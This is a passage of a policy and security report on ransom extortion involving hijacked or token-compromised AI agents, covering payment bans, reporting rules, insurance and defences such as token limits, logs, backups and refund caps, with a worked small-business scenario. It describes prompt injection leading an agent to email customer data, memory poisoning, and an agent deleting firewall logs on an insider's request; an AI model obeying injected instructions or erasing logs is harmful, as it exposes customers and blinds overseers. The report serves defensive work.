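Koch argues that agents reduce the time, skill and money needed at each stage of an attack, so companies too small to interest a human attacker become worth including in automated campaigns. The argument is a forecast based on other people's reports, but cases from late 2026 fit it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports that the campaign took ten days and that victims paid for most of it.

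If 15% of small companies paid $50,000 after a data theft, a successful break-in would be worth $7,500 on average. That assumption is generous, because Sophos' $50,000 figure comes from companies whose data the attackers had encrypted. If one attempt in 20 succeeded, each attempt would be worth $375. Few people would spend several days on an attempt for that, but an agent can make one for a few dollars of computing, or for nothing with a stolen key. Even if only 1.5% of companies paid, each attempt would be worth $37.50.

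Cartwright and colleagues show why deterrence is difficult when failed attempts cost the attacker little. In their model, a company that would pay a ransom of *r* deters an attacker only if attempts fail with a probability of at least *r*/(*F* + *r*), where *F* is the attacker's cost of a failed attempt. If the ransom is $50,000 and a failed attempt costs $1,000, the company has to stop 98% of attempts. If a failed attempt costs $10, it has to stop 99.98%.

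Cheap attacks will not raise criminals' income in proportion. Somebody still has to negotiate, although agents have begun to help, and most victims who pay exchange dozens of messages first. Beginners also make mistakes like JADEPUFFER's lost key, and each mistake gives later victims a reason to doubt that payment works. If enough beginners enter the business, *d* will fall for everyone, and so will the payment rate. Companies would also receive more false claims, because writing a ransom demand takes an agent even less work than stealing data.

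August, Dao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency on Cybersecurity* that cryptocurrency moved attackers from older kinds of attack towards ransomware by making ransoms easier to collect. Cheap agents could also change which crimes attackers choose, but the shift could be towards theft or extortion, since agents lower the cost of stealing cards and credentials as well as the cost of extortion.

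### A forecast to the end of 2027

Thieves who steal data for extortion will probably keep targeting vendors that hold tokens for many customers, and will often ask the vendor for money first. This forecast would be wrong if most publicly documented extortion cases involving agents began with prompt injection attacks on individual companies.

After such thefts, perhaps 1% to 3% of the customers will pay, and most of the money will come from the few with very sensitive data. This estimate would be wrong if a negotiating firm saw more than about 10% of affected companies pay after a theft of ordinary business contacts. If the thieves carried on after several large thefts in a row earned nothing from customers or vendors, they would probably be making money another way, such as by selling the data.

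Payments made only to regain control of an agent, or to buy a list of corrupted entries, should remain very rare. Three or four confirmed payments of this kind in a year would show that owners find it harder to shut down and rebuild their agents than the models assume. Companies are more likely to pay ransoms for locked models and memories, though mainly when they have no copies. If companies with recent, working copies also paid often, their main loss would have to be something other than the files, such as downtime.

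Small companies will probably receive many more demands, and a smaller share of them will pay. If AI agents keep making break-ins cheaper but the number of small victims doesn't grow, extortionists would be limited by human time rather than the cost of the attack. If payment rates rose along with the number of attacks, criminals' agents would be not only saving labour but also finding the victims with the most to lose, or persuading more victims to pay.

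## Evidence on payment bans, reporting rules and insurance

Each ransom helps fund attacks on other companies, so some governments forbid certain victims to pay and others make victims report their payments. Insurers also influence whether victims pay, because many policies cover ransoms. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for attacks that lock files, and some may not apply when a thief copies data through an AI agent.

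### North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina was the first American state to ban ransom payments by public bodies, in a budget passed in late 2021. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* bars state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with an attacker who has encrypted their data and offers to decrypt it, and requires them to consult the state's IT department. Florida followed in 2022. The Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023) forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities to pay "or otherwise comply with a ransom demand".

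StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban includes schools, the state university and the courts, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions. Few other states have copied them. According to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022), experts criticized the bans and party leaders were reluctant to take them up. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor lists Tennessee as a third state with restrictions, and notes that US law generally allows private companies to pay.

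Nobody appears to have published a sound evaluation of either ban. Such a study would compare how attacks and payments changed after each law with how they changed over the same period in similar states without a ban. Only North Carolina's ban covers schools, so if bans deter attackers, attacks on cities should have fallen in both states, but attacks on schools only in North Carolina.

The number of attacks may be too small to show whether the bans worked. The security company Emsisoft counted 106 US state and local government bodies hit by ransomware in 2022, and 95 in 2023. North Carolina and Florida have about a tenth of the country's population, so their combined share would be about ten attacks a year. If the bans prevented a third of these, the count would fall to about seven, a drop that could easily happen by chance. Emsisoft also knew of only one local government that paid in 2022: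 Quincy, Massachusetts, which paid $500,000. If public bodies seldom paid anyway, the bans took little income away from attackers.

The bans also do not stop a public body's supplier from paying. In December 2024 a thief with a stolen login copied student and teacher records from PowerSchool, whose software many American schools use. PowerSchool paid, and received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the data. In May 2025 extortionists used the same data to demand money from individual school districts, including some in North Carolina. North Carolina's ban did not apply to PowerSchool, which is a private company. It may not have applied to the schools either, because the attack did not encrypt any data.

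### The British plan

On 3 December 2026 the UK Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) announced a planned ban on ransom payments by hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Central government departments are already banned from paying. Medium and large businesses would have to report attacks but could still pay. The government plans to include the new measures in its National Security Bill, so they are not yet law.

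The plan is weaker than an earlier version. In *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, Martin (2026) explains that officials had wanted every victim to report attacks, and victims outside the banned sectors to notify the government before paying. Officials could then have blocked payments that broke sanctions law. Under the new plan, a victim reports the attack within 72 hours and sends a second report after 28 days. Victims disclose a payment only after making it, when the police can at best trace the money.

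Attackers may not know whom the ban covers. The government will tell organizations privately if it classes them as critical infrastructure, and will not publish the list. A spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter an attacker who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. The secrecy matters less for hospitals and schools, which anyone can recognize, than for a private company that maintains part of the power grid.

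Suppose a ban stops one in ten of the organizations an attacker reaches from paying, and the attacker cannot tell which ones. If they would otherwise have paid as often and as much as the rest, the attacker's average income falls by a tenth. An automated attempt that brought in $37.50 on average would then bring in about $34, still well above the few dollars it costs in computing. A partial ban therefore gives little protection against attackers who target everyone. It could work better against those who choose their victims by hand, as the Silent Ransom group did with law firms.

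Britain could still produce the first good evidence on bans if the reporting duty started a year or two before the ban. The government would then have counts from before and after the ban, and businesses still allowed to pay would serve as a comparison group. The announcement does not include such a timetable.

### The joint pledge and sanctions

In November 2023 more than 40 countries in the US-led International Counter Ransomware Initiative declared that their national government bodies should not pay ransoms. The pledge is not legally binding and does not cover companies or, in most countries, city governments. It has probably had little effect on criminals' income, since national governments were never their main source of money. A government may also want to abandon such a pledge when the loss from refusing is large enough, as Sandler and Arce argued about hostages.

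Sanctions apply far more widely. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, warned in 2020 and again in 2021 that it could penalize anyone under American jurisdiction who pays a sanctioned person, even if the payer did not know who the recipient was. The warning also covers insurers and negotiating firms. OFAC presumes it will refuse requests for permission to pay, but treats prompt reporting to the police as a strong reason for leniency. Because the rules depend on who receives the money, they apply equally to payments over locked files, stolen data or a hijacked agent.

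Criminals have found ways around the sanctions. After the United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019, the group changed the names of its ransomware several times. By 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, hackers linked to Evil Corp were using LockBit's ransomware, which made them look like any other LockBit affiliate.

The effect of sanctions on LockBit itself is harder to judge. The United States and Britain sanctioned its leader in May 2024, and Chainalysis found that payments to the gang fell by about 79% in the second half of that year. But the police raid on its servers in February, and what officers found there, could have deterred victims from paying even without sanctions.

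A company facing a demand over its agent would have particular trouble checking whom it was paying. The people who extorted Klue's customers used the new name Icarus, and their relation to ShinyHunters is still unclear. This legal risk belongs in *k*, the added cost of paying in the rule for when a victim gains by paying. It is probably larger for a new group than for an established one, because negotiating firms know less about its members.

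Britain has similar sanctions rules but has enforced them little. Martin reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

### Australia's reporting duty

Australia does not ban ransom payments, but since 30 May 2025 it has required many businesses to report them. The duty covers businesses with a yearly turnover of at least A$3 million and the operators of certain critical infrastructure. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting*, they must describe the incident, the demand, the negotiations and the payment within 72 hours of paying. Gifts and services to the extortionist also count as payments.

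Australia introduced a duty to report ransomware payments because the government did not know how often businesses paid. The Australian Government's *Mandatory Ransomware Payment Reporting Obligation* (2024), an analysis written before the law passed, identifies under-reporting as the main obstacle to understanding the problem and helping victims.

According to the first figures, reported in iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026), at least 75 businesses above the threshold and 19 critical infrastructure operators disclosed payments in the eight months to January 2026, or about 12 a month in total. The government may not publish individual amounts. The department expects the number to rise as more businesses learn about the duty to report.

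These figures can't show whether the duty changed behaviour, because nobody counted payments in the same way before May 2025, and a rise could mean more ransoms or more honest reporting. They don't give a payment rate either, because a business that refuses a demand has nothing to report. Britain's planned rule would be more useful here, since it would require reports of attacks as well as payments.

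Some businesses probably do not report. The highest fine is A$19,800, which is small compared with most ransoms, and the government would seldom learn of a secret payment unless the criminals' chats leaked. Courts generally cannot use a report against the business that made it, a rule meant to make reporting safe. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, reports that the Australian Signals Directorate saw 20% more attacks in the year to June 2026. The directorate thinks the rise likely reflects better awareness and reporting, but it still believes that most cybercrime goes unreported.

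### The American reporting rule

A similar US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), has not taken effect. It will require covered organizations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. In November the rule was still under review, and only federal civilian agencies had to report.

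Many commenters on the draft wanted it to cover fewer organizations and to match other federal rules. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should first tie each reporting requirement to a public purpose. For ransom payments, the purpose affects how soon reports are needed and from whom. Police tracing money need them within hours. Researchers measuring how often victims pay can wait a month, but they also need reports from victims who refused.

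### Italy's freeze on families' assets

Italy tried something close to a ban on ransom payments during a long wave of kidnappings. Kidnappings for ransom reached 75 in 1977, and gangs sometimes held hostages for many months. A 1991 law required prosecutors to freeze the assets of a hostage's close family, and allowed them to freeze those of other people who might pay on the family's behalf.

There were already fewer than 20 kidnappings for ransom a year by the late 1980s, before the freeze, and they had almost disappeared by the end of the 1990s. Supporters of the law give it much of the credit, but police had also become better at finding hideouts, courts were passing longer sentences, and organized crime was earning more from drugs. The law applied to the whole country at once, so regions with and without it can't be compared.

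Families also got round the freeze. Giuseppe Soffiantini, a businessman kidnapped in June 1997, came home the following February after his family paid a ransom of several billion lire. Some families may not have reported kidnappings to the police, in which case official figures exaggerate the fall in kidnappings.

A company can hide a data theft more easily than a family can hide a missing relative, so secret payments would probably be a bigger problem under a ban on ransomware payments than in Italy. Italian kidnappers also had to keep a hostage alive somewhere in Italy, where police could find them. Extortionists who work from abroad run less risk of being caught, so a ban would have to deter them with less help from the police.

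### The arguments for and against a ban

The main argument for banning payments is that extortion would stop if nobody paid, and that a ban would make all companies refuse, even though each has little financial reason to refuse alone. A ban could also help a victim negotiate, because a manager who can truthfully say that the law forbids payment has less reason to fear that haggling will provoke the attacker.

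Opponents reply that companies would pay in secret. Uber hid a payment in 2016, even though no ban existed. Two hackers found one of its cloud keys in its private code, copied data on 57 million people and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme for rewarding researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign an agreement to keep quiet. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's security chief of obstructing an official investigation. Supporters of a ban can argue that the conviction gives managers a reason to obey the law. Large companies also need lawyers, banks and accountants to make a big payment, and few of those would take part in a crime.

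If a company paid illegally, the attacker could then threaten to expose the payment. Connell Foley, an American law firm, also reports that critics doubt attackers would know about payment bans before they strike.

Another objection is that a ban would ruin firms that cannot recover on their own. KNP, a British transport group, collapsed in 2023 after ransomware locked its systems, and about 700 people lost their jobs. KNP could not afford the likely ransom and already had money troubles, so its collapse shows what can happen without a decryption key more than what a ban would do. Governments could exempt small firms or help them recover. Britain's plan does both, with £90 million for security help to small and medium-sized businesses. But an exemption leaves attackers free to concentrate on small firms, which are already becoming more attractive targets because automated attacks are cheap.

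Attackers might also test a new ban by attacking a hospital so severely that the government gives in. Ireland's health service faced a similar situation in May 2021, when the Conti gang locked its computers across the country. The government refused to pay, and Conti handed over the key for free about a week later. Recovery still took months and cost roughly €100 million. Opponents can fairly say that a ban would not have reduced the cost of the attack. Supporters can answer that a government that refuses to pay the first few times makes later attacks less profitable, though those first refusals harm patients.

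According to StateScoop, the Ransomware Task Force, a group of specialists from industry and government, agreed that authorities should discourage ransom payments but could not agree on a ban. One person quoted in the article warned that banning payments by some victims could increase attacks on those still allowed to pay.

The objections to a ban are weaker when attackers have stolen data but not locked files. A company rarely collapses because it cannot pay for a promise to delete the data, and such promises have proved unreliable. A ban limited to these payments would therefore do most victims little harm, and it would cover the kind of extortion that token thieves have used so far. But it would be harsh on law firms and clinics, because publication may badly hurt their clients, and it could push some attackers back towards locking files.

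### Whether insurance raises payments or improves security

Critics say cyber insurance feeds extortion, and insured victims in the Dutch police cases did tend to make larger payments, but they were not clearly more likely to pay. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research institute, similarly found no compelling evidence in 2023 that insured victims pay much more often than uninsured ones.

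Insurance can also hold ransoms down. *Kidnap* (2019), by the economist Anja Shortland, describes how insurers who cover kidnapping through the Lloyd's of London market rely on a small group of specialist negotiators. The negotiators start low and take their time, so that one generous payment does not raise the price for the next hostage. Cyber insurers have a reason to settle faster, because their policies often cover income lost while systems are down and a ransom can be cheaper than another week of downtime. They lose that reason when a thief copies data but leaves the systems running, and might then be more willing to support a refusal.

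France uses insurance to get victims to report. Since April 2023 an insurer there may reimburse losses from a cyberattack, including a ransom, only if the victim files a complaint within 72 hours of learning of the attack. A company that pays in secret gives up its cover, which for a large ransom is a much bigger penalty than Australia's fine. No before-and-after study of this rule seems to have been published either.

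The evidence that insurance improves security is mixed. Insurers commonly ask applicants about backups and whether staff need a second step to log in, and they refuse cover or charge more if the answers are poor. In a 2024 Sophos survey, 97% of organizations with a policy had invested in their defences to improve their insurance position. That is weak evidence that attacks on them became less successful, and Sophos sells such defences. RUSI concluded in 2021 that insurance had done less for security than its supporters hoped. Companies with good security also find it easier to buy insurance, so a simple comparison of insured and uninsured companies would overstate how much insurance improves security.

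The weakness at Klue was a forgotten credential from a pilot project, which a questionnaire about staff logins would not have revealed. Insurers could ask applicants to list the tokens their agents and vendors hold, but a small company may not be able to.

### Insurance for losses caused by AI agents

Whether a policy in 2026 covers a hijacked agent depends on its type and wording. Insurers have started to limit cover for AI in general liability policies, which mostly pay for injuries, damaged property and claims such as defamation. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add from January 2026. These exclusions make little difference to ransoms, because general liability policies seldom cover them. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies.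 It could matter more to an agent's vendor, because customers may sue the vendor after a theft.

Ransom cover normally comes from a separate cyber policy. Its extortion clause usually covers threats to publish data as well as threats to lock it, provided the insurer agrees before the company pays. Some insurers have also explicitly added AI to their policies. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, added security failures caused by AI in 2024.

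Prompt injection could still cause a dispute over coverage. Many policies require unauthorized access to the company's systems, but a hijacked agent uses access the company gave it. If Larkfield's agent emailed its customer list to a stranger because of an instruction hidden in a complaint, the insurer might argue that nobody broke in. Larkfield could reply that the attacker had no permission to use the agent. A stolen token is a much clearer case because the thief had no right to use it.

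Refunds the agent sent to the attacker might fall under a separate clause for fraudulent payments, which often has a lower limit. A break-in at the vendor may fall under cover for losses caused by suppliers, which has its own limit. Larkfield would need to ask its insurer about each of these before an attack. No good public count exists of how many policies explicitly include or exclude agents.

### Which rules reach a demand without encryption

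Depending on its wording, a ransomware law may not cover a thief who copies data through an agent without encrypting it. North Carolina's ban mentions only attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it, and CPO Magazine noted that it was unclear whether the ban covers other extortion. Florida's definition of a ransomware incident includes demands for payment to prevent publication of data, but only if the attacker introduced software. The attackers who used Drift's tokens to access Salesforce accounts introduced no software there. The British government describes ransomware as malicious software that encrypts or steals data, so the bill would have the same problem unless it uses a broader definition.

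Australia's law is the clearest. According to the Australian law firm Russell Kennedy, it covers data theft accompanied by a demand and payment, whether or not the attacker locked anything. CIRCIA's definition covers malicious code and any other digital mechanism that compromises the confidentiality of data in order to extort a ransom, so a stolen token should qualify.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply | Does it reach data theft through an agent, with no encryption? |
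|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina ban | In force | State and local bodies, including schools | Probably not |
| Florida ban | In force | State agencies, counties and municipalities | Doubtful if the thief only used a token |
| British ban and reporting duty | Awaiting legislation | Public bodies and critical infrastructure (ban), medium and large organizations (reports) | Depends on the bill |
| Australian reporting duty | In force | Businesses above A$3 million and some infrastructure | Yes, if the victim pays |
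| CIRCIA | Final rule under review | Covered critical infrastructure | Probably |
| US sanctions | In force | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Yes, if the recipient is under sanctions |

The rules less clearly cover demands for payment in return for no longer misusing an agent, or for handing over a list of corrupted entries in its memory. Australia's reporting duty could apply, because it covers payments to anyone who seeks to benefit from a cyber security incident. Neither state ban would clearly apply unless the attacker had also locked or altered data with their own software.

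### Who reports when the vendor was breached

The Department of Home Affairs has published examples that resemble the Klue case. In one, criminals break into a foreign software provider and demand money from each of its customers over stolen data. An Australian customer that pays must report the payment within 72 hours, even though the break-in happened elsewhere. In another, criminals encrypt files at the provider, and the provider pays $5,000 to unlock them. The provider's Australian customer does not have to report the payment, because its systems are unaffected and it does not know about the payment.

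A vendor paying to protect its customers' data falls between these examples. The customer must report the payment only once it knows that somebody paid on its behalf, so vendors largely decide whether the government learns of such payments. Klue has never confirmed paying Icarus, so even if it had paid to keep an Australian customer's records private, that customer would probably have had nothing to report.

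Larkfield would have other duties in either case. Under European and British data protection law, a vendor that loses personal data must tell the company it works for without undue delay. That company then usually has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the theft is unlikely to harm anyone. American states have similar laws, under which the company that owns the data generally has to tell the people affected. None of these duties depends on whether the attacker encrypts data or demands a ransom, so Larkfield would have to tell its customers about the theft even if it paid and the attacker kept his promise.

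## Evidence on defences that reduce the reason to pay

Larkfield has to tell its customers about a theft whether or not it pays, so paying can at most stop the attacker from carrying out his threats. Some defences limit what he can threaten once he is inside, which reduces the loss that paying would avoid. Researchers have measured the effect on payment for only one of these defences, working backups, in the Dutch police cases. Support for the others comes from a few incidents or from reasoning about how agents work.

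### Leaving less to publish

A customer-service agent needs one customer's record at a time, but its token often opens the whole database. Suppose Larkfield has 60,000 customers and its agent looks up 300 a day. If the database limits the agent's token to 500 lookups a day, a thief who uses it from Friday evening to Monday morning gets at most 2,000 records, or about 3%. The thief's lookups would also use up the agent's allowance, so the agent would start failing to answer customers on Saturday, and somebody might notice the problem two days before the ransom demand arrives.

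If publishing every record would cost Larkfield $40,000 in lost orders, publishing 3% of them might cost about $1,300. No ransom would then be worth paying, because the legal fees alone would exceed the loss. The loss would probably not shrink that much, since some customers leave after any theft. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the Klue thefts, which left most customers with little reason to pay.

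The limit has to be in the database, because a thief with a copied token never touches the agent's own software and so bypasses any rules there. Such rules can work very well against prompt injection. Abaev and colleagues cite research in which strict rules about what each tool may receive brought the attack success rate close to zero, but people had to write the rules by hand. Their own system, AgentGuardian, derives the rules from records of the agent's normal work during a trial period. It can learn, for instance, that the agent emails only addresses at its own company, and it can block a sequence of steps that never occurred in the trial, such as exporting data to a file and then emailing the file.

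Abaev and colleagues report that AgentGuardian detected malicious inputs in two agent applications while the agents kept working normally. The method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial. It would also need adapting for Larkfield, because the agent there emails strangers all day. A more useful rule there would allow a customer's details to go only to the address on that customer's record.

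Deleting unused credentials does not make an agent less useful. In the theft at Klue, the attacker probably got in with a credential left over from an abandoned pilot. The hard part is knowing which credentials are unused. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and keys, regularly checking it against what is running, and refusing any key that is not on it. Klue could not establish whose credential the attacker had used, so checks against a register would probably have found it.

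Credentials that expire quickly are worth less to thieves. Most of the tokens in the stolen data that Okta examined in August 2026 had already expired. But a thief can copy a database in an hour, before a short-lived token expires. If he also has the refresh token, as Klue's attacker did, he can keep obtaining new access tokens.

A stronger method ties the token to the program that received it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, the engineers Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend standards such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The program signs each request with a private key, and the service rejects any token that arrives without the right signature. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The protection fails if the thief can copy the private key too, so the key should be stored in hardware that does not release it.

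### Knowing what was taken

A company that can determine for itself which records a thief read does not need the thief to tell it. Coveware reports that many victims of the 2023 MOVEit thefts could work out what Cl0p had accessed or copied, and so relied less on the gang. Few of them paid. In 2025, most victims of the Oracle thefts could not work out what had been taken, and even fewer seem to have paid.

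Logs may have made it easier to refuse to pay in 2023, when more companies still believed that paying would end the matter. By 2025 companies had largely stopped believing this, and according to Coveware they also knew that paying does little to prevent lawsuits. They refused even when they did not know what had been taken. Nobody has compared victims with and without good logs in the same campaign, so the effect of logs on payment is unknown.

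Logs are still useful to a company that has already decided not to pay. They let it notify only the affected customers and recognize a bluff by someone who copied nothing. Because the database logs a thief's queries under the agent's name, Larkfield would have to compare the database's log with the agent's own. If the agent's log lists 900 lookups over a weekend and the database's log lists 41,300, someone else made the other 40,400.

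The comparison works only if the attacker cannot change the logs. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend that agents have no permission to write to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. They also warn that complete logs of an agent's reasoning are long, repetitive and hard to search. To find out what a thief took, Larkfield mainly needs the much shorter list of records that somebody opened.

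### Restoring an agent without the attacker's key

The Dutch result on backups is the strongest evidence for any of these defences, but it comes from companies with ordinary files and servers. Nobody has measured whether backups of an agent have the same effect, although they should work for the same reason. Drawing on other people's reports rather than an experiment, Koch recommends tested backups, practice restorations and a replacement supplier.

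To restore its agent, Larkfield or its vendor would need backups of the customer database and the agent's instructions, tool settings and memory, plus either the search index or the documents from which to rebuild it. A vendor with a fine-tuned model also needs the model file and preferably the training data. Storing a model with 70 billion parameters costs about $3 a month, assuming two bytes per parameter (about 140 gigabytes in total) and a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte, while Sysdig's lowest estimate for rebuilding a fine-tuned model is $75,000.

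Backups fail when the attacker can reach them. JADEPUFFER's agent deleted the history of the settings it had encrypted, and one run of ENCFORGE could lock every model on a shared drive. Larkfield should therefore keep its backups in a separate account, under a login that neither the agent nor its server holds, with deletion blocked for a fixed period. To test them, it should restore the whole agent on a clean machine and give it, say, 50 old customer emails, because a model file can load even when the settings that connect it to the database are missing. Backups of the agent's memory also create a second set of customers' details to steal, so Larkfield should encrypt them and delete old ones after a few months.

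The company also needs a way to work while the agent is off, and the owner does not always choose when that happens. Salesforce disabled Klue's app for every customer and removed Drift from its marketplace, so companies lost those tools whether or not anyone had demanded money from them. If Larkfield's agent answers 300 emails a day and a person needs four minutes for each, replacing it takes 20 hours of work a day, or nearly three people. Those people need their own logins to the database and some practice. The six agencies also recommend that agents keep working in part when some functions fail. With refunds switched off, Larkfield's agent could still answer questions about deliveries.

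### Stopping misuse within minutes

If the payment service allows the agent only $2,000 of refunds a day, an attacker cannot take $72,000 in an hour, and once he reaches the cap he can offer the victim little in return for payment. The cap has to be in the payment service, since a thief with the token can ignore a rule in the agent's instructions. A similar cap on the account with the AI provider limits the cost of stolen model access. With either cap, an attacker who uses up the allowance also stops the agent's genuine work, but for a furniture shop a short outage is usually better than an unlimited loss.

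Human approval can stop irreversible actions. The six agencies recommend that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, based on how much harm an action could do, how likely that harm is and whether the action can be reversed. Their examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records. Approval becomes less effective the more often it is required. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this effect with attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one to make the requests stop.

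Larkfield could let the agent refund the card that paid for the order and require a person to approve refunds to any other account. An attacker gains little from sending money back to genuine customers, so staff would only have to review the refunds he wants and perhaps five genuine ones a day. Staff should also know that the agent will never ask them for a password. NIST warns that agents can request credentials through the feature they use to ask people for extra information, and a hijacked agent could do this.

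The last resort is to switch everything off. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, recommends building ways to block or terminate agents quickly and running drills. The advice is still sensible for Larkfield, although it is mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, and its definition of an incident excludes agents that follow an attacker's injected instructions.

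To stop the thief as well as the agent, Larkfield has to pause the agent, revoke its tokens at every service, end open sessions and block the vendor from obtaining new tokens. In a drill, somebody should then try the old tokens at each service, so that Larkfield learns before a theft whether any still work. Even a fast response can come too late. Klue shut its systems down within a day, but the attackers already had the data.

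### Undoing false records

There is no public case of an attacker selling a list of his changes to an agent's memory, so only reasoning supports the defence against this. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions and being able to restore one known to be good. If Larkfield saves the memory every night and knows the attacker got in on Friday, it can restore Thursday's copy and lose a few days of notes.

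If Larkfield doesn't know when the attacker planted the false notes, it needs to know where each note came from. If every note records the time and the email that prompted it, Larkfield could delete the notes that came from the attacker's emails and keep the rest. It could also keep each customer's notes separate, so that a false note planted through one customer's email does not affect the others. An attacker who can write to the memory directly could forge these labels, so the nightly copies should be out of his reach, as with other backups.

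Going back to an earlier copy is much harder for the hospital whose agent writes to patients' records, because it would also erase what doctors have since written in them. The hospital needs a log of the old and new values for each of the agent's changes. Suppose the agent made 60,000 changes in a month and each takes a minute to check, or 1,000 hours in all. If the log shows that 3,000 of them came from sessions in which the agent had read something from outside the hospital, staff can check those first in about 50 hours, and the attacker's list would then add little.

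### Deciding before the demand arrives

Veeam recommends that companies treat non-payment as the base scenario. This default is easier to keep than a public pledge never to pay, because it leaves room for a case in which the backups have failed and the business cannot run. Its main effect is that anyone who wants to pay must explain what the payment would buy. Veeam's advice is informed by the cases its subsidiary Coveware sees, which number in the hundreds a year at most, but Veeam also sells backup software and so has a commercial interest in the advice.

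The decision whether to pay should belong to named people at the top of the company, with deputies for holidays. The Uber case shows the danger of leaving it to the security chief, who may be tempted to hide a failure. A different person should be able to switch off the agent without asking anyone, because a few hours of lost service do much less damage than a few hours of theft. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, suggests that executives review the plan every quarter and after any major change, such as a break-in at a vendor. He also suggests that companies treat each OAuth approval as a security control, where many now treat it as office administration.

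Disclosing a breach early takes away some of the attacker's leverage. Veeam warns that attackers may contact a company's clients first, with a sample of the stolen data, to make them press for payment. That works less well if the company has already told them. Huntress had published the extortionists' emails and its own account of the stolen data, so Icarus had little left to reveal. Larkfield's customers would still mind seeing their home addresses online, even with early notice.

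### The first 48 hours at Larkfield

Suppose thieves break into Larkfield's vendor on a Friday evening and copy the tokens for the mailbox, the customer database and the payment service. At nine on Monday morning the owner receives 20 customers' records and a demand for $30,000 within 48 hours. Larkfield has rehearsed its switch-off, capped refunds and kept database logs that the agent cannot change, but it has not yet limited lookups.

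The owner phones the operations manager, because the thieves may be reading the company's email. By half past nine she has paused the agent, revoked its tokens at all three services and ended open sessions. This follows FINRA's advice to brokerage firms after the Klue theft, which was to revoke and replace the tokens, end sessions and search the logs for bursts of queries. She does not issue new tokens yet, because they would go to the vendor. Before anyone resets the agent, she copies its memory, settings and logs. Three colleagues start answering customers by hand.

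By noon she has compared the logs and knows that the thieves read about 40,400 records, including the 20 in the sample. If the sample had included something the agent could not read, such as staff salaries, the thieves would have had another way in, and Larkfield would have had to search its whole network. The payment service shows several days of refunds up to the cap, and Larkfield asks its payment company to reverse them.

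On Monday afternoon, staff search the mailbox for passwords and keys and replace any they find. The owner calls the vendor, the police, a lawyer and the insurer. American companies can report to the FBI or CISA, both of which ask for prompt reports. The vendor admits that several other customers have received the same demand.

On Tuesday morning the owner, the lawyer and the operations manager go through four questions that Umerley recommends: what they have verified, what the attacker claims, what they are assuming for now, and what would change their decision. They have verified the number of records. The thieves claim that they will delete everything after payment. Larkfield is assuming that the break-in at the vendor was the only way in and that nobody else has a copy, which it cannot check.

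The lawyer asks whether any customer could be in danger if the addresses became public, for example someone hiding from a violent former partner. They find one complaint from a customer that mentions this. Paying would not reliably protect her, so the operations manager phones her that morning. For everyone else, $30,000 is far more than the attacker's silence would be worth to Larkfield, so it keeps to its default of not paying.

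Larkfield does not reply to the thieves. Companies often ask attackers for a sample to find out what they have, but Larkfield already knows from its logs. Coveware also warns that contact can bring harassment, including "swatting", in which criminals make false emergency calls to send armed police to an executive's home.

On Tuesday afternoon Larkfield emails the 40,400 affected customers to explain what the thieves took and warn them about fake delivery messages. Without the logs it would have had to email all 60,000. If any affected customers live in Britain or the European Union, Larkfield must report to the regulator by nine on Thursday. The ransom deadline passes on Wednesday morning, and the thieves may publish the records that day, later or never. The agent stays off until the vendor can explain how the thieves got in. When the agent is turned back on, its token should be limited to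 500 lookups a day.

Larkfield could do all this with ordinary staff, but only because they had prepared. The log comparison, which needs records from before the theft, and the switch-off, which staff had practised, would be the hardest steps to improvise. The timetable also depends on the vendor responding promptly, and Salesloft and Klue both took more than a day to tell customers what had happened.

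### Official guidance on agents' access

The fullest official advice is the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, including CISA and Britain's NCSC. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and only the permissions its task needs. Its credentials should expire when the job is done, and high-impact actions should need fresh ones. For a list of threats, the agencies refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. Koch notes that one of OWASP's lists includes "Excessive Agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

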